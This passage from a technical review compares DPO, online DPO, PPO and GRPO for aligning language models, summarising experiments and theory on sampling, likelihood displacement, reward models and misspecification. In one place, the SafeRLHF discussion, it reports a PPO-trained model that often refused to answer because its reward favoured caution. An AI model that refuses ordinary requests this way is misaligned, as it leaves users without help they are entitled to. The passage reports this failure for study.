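
*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts. The bad policy's implicit reward for the third response is very high because the response went from almost never appearing to appearing nine times in ten. If the third response then loses to the first, the DPO loss on that pair is very large and the update makes the third response less likely.

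*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) supports this by proving that the DPO loss has exactly one minimum if every response has a nonzero chance of entering the dataset and nonzero probability under the reference model. The counterexample breaks both conditions. The extra solutions therefore come from the loss combined with incomplete data, and online sampling supplies at least part of what is missing.

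The proof assumes the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, so it doesn't cover misspecification. In practice, training also samples only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and online DPO can correct a bad response only after the policy has started to generate it.

### The chat results

Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, so their experiments are more relevant to online DPO than most from that period, though they did not include fully online DPO. In the chat runs, a learned reward model labeled the policy's new responses.

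They trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. Offline DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Generating new responses closed about three fifths of the gap between offline DPO and PPO.

The remaining gap between PPO and iterative DPO was small, and comparisons of their responses favor PPO only weakly. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 36 times and iterative DPO's 28 times, with 36 ties. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large among the 64 decided cases would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The gap was smaller among human raters, who preferred PPO 38% of the time and iterative DPO 33%.

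The difference was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The team built pairs that favored the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and in some runs fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

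| Method | Extra fine-tuning on safe responses | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO | Yes | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Yes | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Yes | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | No | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO | Yes | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety but remained far less helpful, which fits the view that something other than old data holds DPO back. But PPO could fail in the same way. When the team removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, and the model often refused to answer. They explained that the reward model had learned only about safety, and refusing is always safe. So either loss can produce a safe but useless policy if the training signal rewards caution too much. The experiment also doesn't separate the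 effect of the loss from the effect of turning the reward model's scores into pairs.

### The code results

Code is a better test of the loss because unit tests measure correctness almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models of three sizes on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The PPO reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved within five attempts.

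| Model and difficulty | Before preference training | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34B, interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| 34B, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO made every model worse. PPO slightly hurt the smallest model and helped the larger ones, more than doubling the 34B model's score on competition problems.

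On CodeContests, a harder dataset, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten. The fine-tuned 34B model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, a record at the time, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved no problems and often produced meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO's drop to 3.2% looks more like a breakdown in training than a modest weakness in the loss.

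The way the team built the APPS pairs may explain part of the failure. They sampled only five programs per prompt from the policy, and when none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This must have happened often. Before preference training, the 34B model failed on about 90% of interview-level test problems in five attempts, although it may have done better on the training problems. The dataset's solutions differed from the policy's programs in style as well as correctness, so DPO could reduce its loss by learning to tell the two sources apart. PPO never trained on the dataset's solutions at this stage. Meta's later experiments skipped prompts with no correct sample.

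Another of the team's tests suggests that this kind of mismatch matters a lot. They trained the 13B model on APPS from two starting points and measured the average share of problems solved in five attempts. Starting from the original Code Llama, DPO reached 0.24% and PPO 13.8%. Starting from a version already fine-tuned on APPS, which was closer to the preference data, DPO reached 12.8% and PPO 15.1%. PPO's lead shrank from more than 13 points to about 2. Changing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 made almost no difference to DPO, so a badly chosen penalty is unlikely to explain its weaker results.

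The methods also got different amounts of training. PPO ran for 16 passes through the code prompts, and the team kept the version that did best on validation problems. They stopped DPO after one pass because its performance was already getting worse. More of the same training wouldn't have helped DPO, but fresh pairs at every update might have.

### How much PPO's tuning mattered

PPO needed changes to win on APPS. Xu and colleagues began with a standard version that used batches of 64 responses and added three changes one after another. The first, advantage normalization, rescaled the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The second increased the batch size to 512 responses. The third replaced the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's recent weights, so that the KL penalty didn't tie the policy to its starting point.

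| PPO version | APPS introductory, 34B | HH-RLHF reward, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 0.718 |

Standard PPO scored far below iterative DPO's 34.2% on the same introductory problems, and less than half as high as the model it started from. Tuning raised PPO's score by 26 points, which put it 10 points ahead of iterative DPO. For DPO, the team searched over batch sizes and tried a few values of $\beta$, but reported no comparable series of improvements. The code results therefore show that a well-tuned PPO beat a fairly plain iterative DPO. Tuning doesn't explain the chat results, though, because even standard PPO scored higher than iterative DPO on HH-RLHF.

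### Why chosen responses become less likely

In the counterexample, probability moves from the compared responses to one that nobody has judged. Something similar happens in real language models, where even the chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*.

The loss allows this because, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes, it constrains only the margin between the two responses. Suppose both responses start with a probability of $e^{-100}$, and training lowers the chosen one to $e^{-110}$ and the rejected one to $e^{-130}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response.

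Since probabilities must add up to one, other responses gain what the chosen and rejected responses lose. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes gains for tokens that appear in neither response, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses lose probability on test data as well as training data. This can be harmless, for example when a model becomes less likely to write one good answer and more likely to write a paraphrase of it. Razin and colleagues call displacement *catastrophic* when the probability goes to much worse responses.

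They produced catastrophic cases in a very simple setting. A model read a statement and said in one word whether it agreed, and DPO trained it on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. When DPO trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" became much more likely.

This happens because of how a language model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) called the *hidden state*, and each word also has a vector. The better the two match, the higher the word's score. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. For example, each vector might contain only one number, which measures how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If "No"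 is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1, so the update makes the hidden state less negative. For each unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, while the score of "Yes" rises by 1. The update therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

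$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

where the first term grows as the two sums point in the same direction. They sorted a large preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Counting how many characters the two responses shared was a poor predictor.

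Other researchers blame the loss itself. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss depends on logarithms of probabilities, which change faster when a probability is small. Raising a chosen response from 10% to 11% changes its logarithm by about 0.1, while cutting a rejected one from 2% to 1% changes its logarithm by about 0.7, seven times as much. Ma and colleagues call this *gradient imbalance* and tried to correct it by weighting the two responses differently. On SafeRLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model reached a safety rate of 86.2% with their version, compared with 68.2% with DPO. They didn't run PPO on the same task, so the result shows that offline DPO can be improved but not how much of PPO's lead the imbalance explains.

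### Whether the problem persists online

There is good reason to expect less displacement online. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and training pushes down the 1% token. The update raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token's lead grows. Researchers call this the *squeezing effect*. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing is weaker with on-policy data, because the policy already assigns fairly high probability to its own rejected responses.

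As this argument predicts, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen responses did not fall substantially in their online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics. Earlier work on iterative DPO had countered such a fall by adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, but the term brought no benefit in these runs. The evidence comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

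Tang and colleagues found that winning responses from the original dataset became less probable in their online runs, though the fall was smaller than offline. That fall may be appropriate if the online policy is finding better responses, and it doesn't show that the policy became less likely to generate its own chosen responses.

Training on responses written by the policy itself is not enough to prevent the problem. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the update lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a very similar one, as with "No" and "Never". Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the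 drop. Adding an imitation term also prevented it, though less effectively.

The model wrote all these pairs before training began, so this was offline DPO on data that started out on-policy. Online DPO might have corrected itself, because as the policy began to comply with unsafe requests, more of its new pairs would have contained a refusal and a harmful answer, and training on those pairs teaches the policy to refuse. Razin and colleagues didn't test this.

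GRPO has a similar problem even though it trains on fresh samples and uses a different loss. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, then measured how one GRPO update changed the probability of the correct ones. The probability barely rose for some problems and fell for others. The worst cases were problems where a wrong solution was mostly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Because all tokens in a response get the same advantage, GRPO also penalizes the correct steps that a wrong solution shares with correct ones.

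Ignoring the wrong solutions altogether made the correct ones more likely, but it also lowered one model's average benchmark performance by 1.3%. So making bad responses less likely helps somewhat, even when it also makes good ones less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise suggests that learning from bad responses may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

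The effect can become severe in longer tasks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. In one GRPO run, the probability of correct responses stagnated, declined slowly from about step 60 while rewards were still rising, then dropped sharply after step 120 until training collapsed. By step 140, around 60% of wrong answers began with a good search query, which GRPO penalized along with the mistakes that followed. They note that PPO stays comparatively stable on such tasks, plausibly because its value network can credit a good first query even when the final answer is wrong. GRPO and online DPO both lack a value network, so falling likelihood gives little reason to prefer GRPO to online DPO, but it may give some reason to prefer PPO to either.

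## The view that the reward model decides

A third explanation is that the reward model makes the difference. PPO and the usual form of online DPO learn from a reward model that can score any new response, while offline DPO has only a fixed set of labels. If so, online DPO should match PPO when both use the same reward model, and a poor reward model should hold both back. A reward model also has less to learn, because it only needs to recognize good responses, while DPO trains a single network both to recognize them and to write them.

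### What a better reward model adds

Ivison and colleagues varied the algorithm and the reward model separately. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, once with offline DPO and once with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Offline DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
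| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, with over six points between DPO's best and worst results. PPO's lead was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, but it trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that came from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On every other dataset, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

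The team then replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The larger model was clearly better at selecting responses. Using it to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller model. Little of this advantage remained after PPO training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a wider mix of data, scored 79.8 on a benchmark for reward models, compared with 61.0 for the original 13-billion-parameter model, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse overall.

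So the third explanation fits the mathematics results here well and the other results poorly. The mathematics gain also doesn't depend on anything specific to PPO. Online DPO can use a 70-billion-parameter reward model too, and unlike offline DPO, it can train on prompts that nobody has labeled. Training on such prompts helped PPO a lot. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised the starting policy's accuracy from 46% to 62%. Ivison and colleagues didn't run online DPO, so their results don't show whether it would have gained as much.

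### Why the detour should gain nothing

As Tang and colleagues noted, a reward model fitted to the same pairs as DPO adds no new human judgments, so it is odd that using one helps at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the data-processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing data can lose information but never add any.

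They turned this into a theorem about *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the two-stage method that fits a reward model to the pairs and then finds the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. PPO is one way to carry out the second stage. Suppose that reward models can express exactly the same functions as the implicit rewards of policies. The argument then has two steps:

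1. DPO looks for the implicit reward that best explains the pairs, and RLHF looks for the reward model that best explains them. Both minimize the same loss over the same functions, so both find the same function $\hat r$.
2. RLHF next looks for the best policy for $\hat r$. That is the policy whose implicit reward is $\hat r$, and DPO has already found it.

The proof assumes perfect optimization and, when there is a reference model, a policy class that contains the best-fitting policies. It doesn't require the pairs to cover every response. Xu and colleagues' counterexample, where DPO had a solution that PPO could never reach, doesn't contradict this because it gives the third response a probability of exactly zero under the reference model. If that probability were above zero, a reward model trained on the single pair could give the third response an enormous score, and perfect reinforcement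 learning would then produce a policy that chooses it too.

### When judging is easier than writing

Real models don't behave as the theorem predicts. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes experiments on summarizing forum posts with Pythia, a family of small open models. Every run used the DPO loss, so a difference in loss can't explain the results. Offline DPO trained on about 93,000 human-labeled pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the new pair. The reward model had the same architecture, starting point and training pairs as the offline DPO policy. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

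| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points after the same number of updates. A second pass of offline DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so longer training alone doesn't explain the result in the last row.

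Swamy and colleagues explain the result by a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that on many tasks it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. For example, if a poem earns a reward when its last line rhymes with its first, a judge needs to compare only two words, but a writer has to plan the lines in between so that they lead to the rhyme. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from a modest number of pairs, and the second stage can then return only policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but are best only for a complicated reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that if DPO could limit its search to the smaller set, it would find the same policy as RLHF. Nobody knows how to impose that limit directly,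 but learning a reward model first imposes it indirectly.

Several results fit this view. The separate reward model predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and it was better at picking the best of many responses. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among the responses of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts for online DPO raised win rates by only about half a point, so the number of new samples wasn't the reason for its lead.

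### Two tasks where the advantage vanished

The hypothesis also predicts that online DPO will lose its lead when judging is as hard as writing. The team created two such tasks. The first was to summarize a post in two words, which takes almost no planning. Online DPO raised the win rate of the offline DPO policy only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second task replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. The reward model never saw the reference summaries for new posts, so it would have had to guess their wording, and a model that could do that could also write them. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this task, slightly below the 0.354 of the offline policy it started from, while another pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

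Both results came out as predicted, but other explanations would lead to the same predictions. On the ROUGE-L task the reward model was probably inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model removes the benefit of new samples whatever the reason for that benefit. A policy that writes only two words has little room to drift from its training data, so out-of-date samples should also do less harm. In another test, included in the first version of the paper but not in the revision, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the pairs. Under their hypothesis, the gap should close once there are enough pairs to determine the best policy everywhere. It stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points throughout, which they took to mean that the full dataset was still far too small.

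The method called online DPO in these experiments is also a limited version of it. The policy wrote all its responses before training began, which on Meta's scale is one round of iterative DPO, so the gain didn't depend on refreshing the samples during training. Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay seems to conflict with this result, because offline training gained little there even though a preference model had labeled a huge number of new responses. The difference may be that Swamy and colleagues' responses all came from the policy that was about to train on them, while the shuffled file mixed in responses that the policy would hardly ever have written at that stage. A good reward or preference model may help only when it judges responses that the policy is reasonably likely to write.

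The results show that a reward model can improve a policy without any change to the DPO loss, which is encouraging for online DPO. But there was no PPO run either, and PPO might have gained more from the same reward model.

### Four cases of misspecification

The equivalence theorem assumes that reward models and policies can express the same things. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when one or both are too weak. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and measure a policy by its *value*, which is its average true reward minus the KL penalty. A reward model class is misspecified if it can't represent the true reward, and a policy class if it can't represent the policy with the highest value.

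| | Reward models can represent the true reward | Reward models can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it; RLHF may not |
| **Policies can't** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even online | Either can win; if the two classes are equivalent, RLHF ties with offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |

Shi and colleagues think that a weak policy is more likely than a weak reward model of the same size, for much the same reason that Swamy and colleagues give. A reward model only has to score finished responses. The best policy has to put a value on every unfinished one. If $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$, that value is

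$$q^*(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(y_{\le t},s)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the next token, and $q^*$ equals the true reward once the response is complete. The formula works backward from the end, averaging over everything the reference model might write next. Even if the reward itself is simple, $q^*$ mixes it with all the habits of the reference model, and a DPO policy has to learn the mixture.

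### When both models are strong enough

If neither class is misspecified, RLHF and DPO have the same best solution, but they could still take different routes to it. Theorem 2 in the paper says when online DPO takes nearly the same route as reinforcement learning. It uses a special way of choosing pairs, the PILAF sampler, which corrects for the shape of the sigmoid. The sigmoid is almost flat when the implicit rewards of two responses are far apart, so an error in such a gap has little effect on the DPO gradient. PILAF makes up for this by sampling these pairs more often. For a given prompt, the gradient of the online DPO loss is then

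$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}}=\frac{2\beta}{Z}\,\nabla\Big(-V+\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,e^2\big]\Big),\qquad |\epsilon|\le\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R+\delta)}.$$

Here $V$ is the policy's value, $Z$ is a positive scaling factor, and $e$ is the error in the implicit reward's gap between two responses. The largest such error is $\delta$, the true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Without the $\epsilon$ term, each online DPO update would move the policy in exactly the direction that increases its value, as reinforcement learning aims to do.

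The size of the $\epsilon$ term depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. With $\delta=0.5$, the theorem bounds $\epsilon$ below about 0.32 if rewards range from 0 to 1, but only below about 4.4 if they range from 0 to 4. In the second case, the extra term can be larger than the error it multiplies. So the theorem gives reason to expect online DPO to behave like reinforcement learning only when the reward scale is modest or the policy already fits the rewards well, which a policy class that is too weak may never do.

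### When the policy is too weak

Proposition 4 shows that in this case even online DPO with the PILAF sampler can end up with a worse policy than RLHF. The proof uses a prompt with three possible responses. The first two each have a reward of 12, and the third has a reward of 0. The reference model produces each response a third of the time, and $\beta=1$. The policy has one parameter, $x$, which can range from −4 to 4. It gives the three responses scores of $x/2$, $-x/2$ and 0, and converts these scores into probabilities. It can therefore make the third response rarer only by favoring one of the first two over the other.

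| | First | Second | Third | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, which this class can't represent | 50% | 50% | 0% | 11.6 |
| RLHF ($x=4$) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 9.9 |
| Offline and online DPO ($x=0$) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8.0 |

RLHF allows a lopsided policy because neglecting one of two equally good responses loses no reward and adds only a small KL penalty. DPO treats the policy as a reward model, so favoring the first response over the second amounts to predicting that people prefer it. Since people have no such preference, the loss on pairs that compare the two responses pulls $x$ back to zero. Sampling from the current policy doesn't prevent this, because some pairs will compare the two good responses as long as the policy produces both. In this example, ordinary on-policy sampling leads to the same result as PILAF.

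Theorem 2 is consistent with this. The true gap between the first and third responses is 12, but the policy class can express a gap of at most 2, so $\delta$ is always at least 10 and the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### When the reward model is weak

The same three responses can also make RLHF fail. Suppose the policy is now unrestricted but the reward model must score the third response halfway between the other two. The reward model can't score both good responses above the third, and the best fit to the preferences gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimize, so it leaves the policy at a value of 8.0. DPO doesn't use the reward model and reaches 11.6.

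In Proposition 7, the policy class and the reward model class are too weak in the same way, because both always place the third response halfway between the other two. The true rewards are now 24, 12 and 0, so the second response belongs above the third. But any policy that favors the first response over the second must place the second below the third.

Offline DPO gives all three comparisons equal weight and compromises at $x\approx1.5$, where the policy writes the best response 59% of the time and has a value of 15.6. RLHF fits its reward model to the same comparisons and makes the same compromise. Online DPO, with ordinary on-policy sampling, moves to $x=4$, where the policy writes the best response 87% of the time and has a value of 20.3. As the second response becomes rare, the comparisons between the second and the third, which the policy gets wrong, also become rare. By the end they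 make up less than 2% of the pairs that contain two different responses. A weak model does better if it uses its limited capacity on responses that the policy writes.

### Learning from few comparisons

All these results assume unlimited data. Shi and colleagues also compare how accurately a reward model and DPO can learn the true reward from $n$ pairs. They use a task with two-token responses. Each token has $d$ features, but the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. A reward model can exploit this. A DPO policy has to choose the first token with an eye to what the second might earn, and this generally makes all $d$ features relevant. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the average squared error in the reward gaps between paired responses is

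$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model}\qquad\text{and at least}\qquad\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

The difference is large if $k$ is tiny, but in practice the difference may be smaller. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a good reward model needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, DPO's error would then be about 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's, according to the formulas.

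The faster rate also requires searching all possible sets of $k$ features, which quickly becomes infeasible. A practical alternative is to penalize large weights, for which the proven error is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, and in that range this method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The theorem illustrates why a simple reward can turn into a complicated policy, but it doesn't prove that reward models trained in the ordinary way have a large advantage.

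### Who labels the pairs

In this theory, Shi and colleagues assume that online DPO labels every new pair using the true preferences, as if people kept comparing responses throughout training. In most real runs, a reward model trained beforehand labels the pairs instead, always marking the higher-scoring response as chosen, however small the difference.

Online DPO with a learned reward model loses the advantage that DPO has when the reward model is weak. A judge that scores all three responses equally gives online DPO no more to learn from than it gives PPO. Online DPO's win in Proposition 7 is also partly a matter of extra information, since it gets new true labels while RLHF has to make do with a reward model fitted once. If that reward model labeled the new pairs, with the odds that its scores imply, online DPO would settle at $x\approx1.5$ like RLHF. (If it always chose the higher-scoring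 response, online DPO would still reach $x=4$, but only because the reward model happens to rank the best response first.)

If a reward model can learn the true reward from fewer pairs, as the sample-efficiency result suggests, online DPO benefits as much as PPO does, because the reward model can label as many new responses as the policy needs. Offline DPO, and online DPO that relies on a limited supply of human labels, would still have to learn the complicated policy directly from a small number of comparisons.

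Proposition 4, the strongest theoretical argument against online DPO, also depends on the labels. In its example, online DPO gets stuck because people are evenly split between the two good responses. A reward model that scored the first one even slightly higher would mark it as chosen every time, and online DPO would move to $x=4$, the same policy that RLHF finds. A verifier would mark the first two responses as correct and the third as wrong, so the trainer would always pair a correct response with a wrong one. Once chance made the first response a little more common than the second, it would appear as the chosen response more often, and each update would favor it further until $x$ reached 4. So the proposition applies to online DPO trained on true preferences, or on labels that a reward model samples with matching odds, but the versions that developers most often use wouldn't get stuck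 in its example. They might in other examples, but Shi and colleagues don't analyze those versions.

Always choosing the higher-scoring response also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the difference. A response that is barely better and one that is vastly better produce the same label, and DPO keeps widening the margin in both cases. PPO and GRPO instead receive the scores themselves. Theorem 2 assumes that labels are drawn with the true odds, so it no longer guarantees that online DPO follows the direction of reinforcement learning.

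### From GPT-2 to larger models

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward and trained on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As the theory predicted, RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak, and RLHF fell behind when both were weak. With two strong models, RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled up the rewards.

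The RLHF runs didn't use PPO, however. For stability, the researchers replaced it with a loss on pairs of new responses,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\hat g_\theta)^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses and $\hat g_\theta$ is the gap between their implicit rewards. The loss is lowest when the two gaps are equal. Both methods therefore learned from pairs of the policy's own responses, and neither had a value network or clipping. Online DPO also received the exact preference odds for each pair, which a normal run wouldn't provide. The experiment is a fair test of the theory, but it says little about how PPO would do against online DPO in practice.

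In a separate test of data efficiency, the team trained DPO and a reward model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward model learned the preferences better, especially with fewer pairs. The team also cites similar results by other researchers for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, so the evidence on data efficiency isn't limited to GPT-2.

Their evidence from larger models for the other cases is weaker. They cite Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L test for Proposition 4, but the reward in that test was very hard to learn, while the proposition assumes a perfect reward model. They also cite Ivison and colleagues' PPO results, where the only DPO tested was offline, and Xu and colleagues' results on code, where the two methods differed in much more than what the policy could represent. None of these studies measured whether the policy class was too weak.

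That would be hard to measure in a large model. A policy with three responses and one adjustable number shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how much it hurts performance. Freezing half of a small network is more realistic, and developers who train only a small part of a large model to save memory impose a similar restriction. A model with many billions of trainable parameters is much less restricted, so the disadvantage of a weak policy may shrink with scale. Tang and colleagues' finding that the gap between online and offline training narrowed as the policy grew is consistent with this, though it has other possible causes. Swamy and colleagues found gaps of 6.4 and 5.9 points at two model sizes, but the sizes are too close together to show a trend.

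Mathematics and code tasks with a verifiable reward do not need a reward model, so the results cannot suffer from one that is weak or short of data. Online DPO and GRPO then get the same correct judgments, and any remaining difference must come from how each method uses them.

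## How the DPO and GRPO updates differ on the same responses

Suppose the current policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and a verifier marks $m$ of them correct and the other $n$ incorrect. Online DPO and GRPO can both train on these responses. The easiest way to compare them is through the *score* of each response, which in statistics means the gradient of its log-probability, not a grade:

$$s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

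A small step along $s(y)$ makes the response $y$ more likely, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less likely. Leaving aside the KL penalty, both updates are weighted sums of these scores and differ only in the weights.

### The two gradients

In the first update after sampling, every probability ratio $\rho_t$ in the GRPO loss equals 1, so clipping has no effect. Without the division by response length, GRPO then moves the policy along the average of $\hat A_i\,s(y_i)$. The rewards have a mean of $m/K$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{mn}/K$, which makes the advantage $\sqrt{n/m}$ for each correct response and $-\sqrt{m/n}$ for each incorrect one. If $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean scores of the correct and incorrect responses, the update is

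$$\frac1K\Big(m\sqrt{\tfrac nm}\;\bar s_+-n\sqrt{\tfrac mn}\;\bar s_-\Big)=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the weight $mn/K^2$ instead. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that $\sqrt{mn}/K$ is the standard deviation. The undivided update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves one factor of it in GRPO's weight.

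For DPO, recall that $\Delta$ is the margin by which the policy, compared with the reference model, favors the chosen response. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and the step that reduces it is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[s(y_c)-s(y_r)\big].$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.05 at a margin of 0 and about 0.012 at a margin of 20. It is 0.088 at a margin of −20, where the policy has moved toward the wrong response.

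If the trainer picks one correct and one incorrect response at random, the difference between their scores is $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ on average. So when all margins are zero, DPO's average step for this prompt points in exactly the same direction as GRPO's. The sizes for eight responses are:

| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DPO, zero margin, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
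| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

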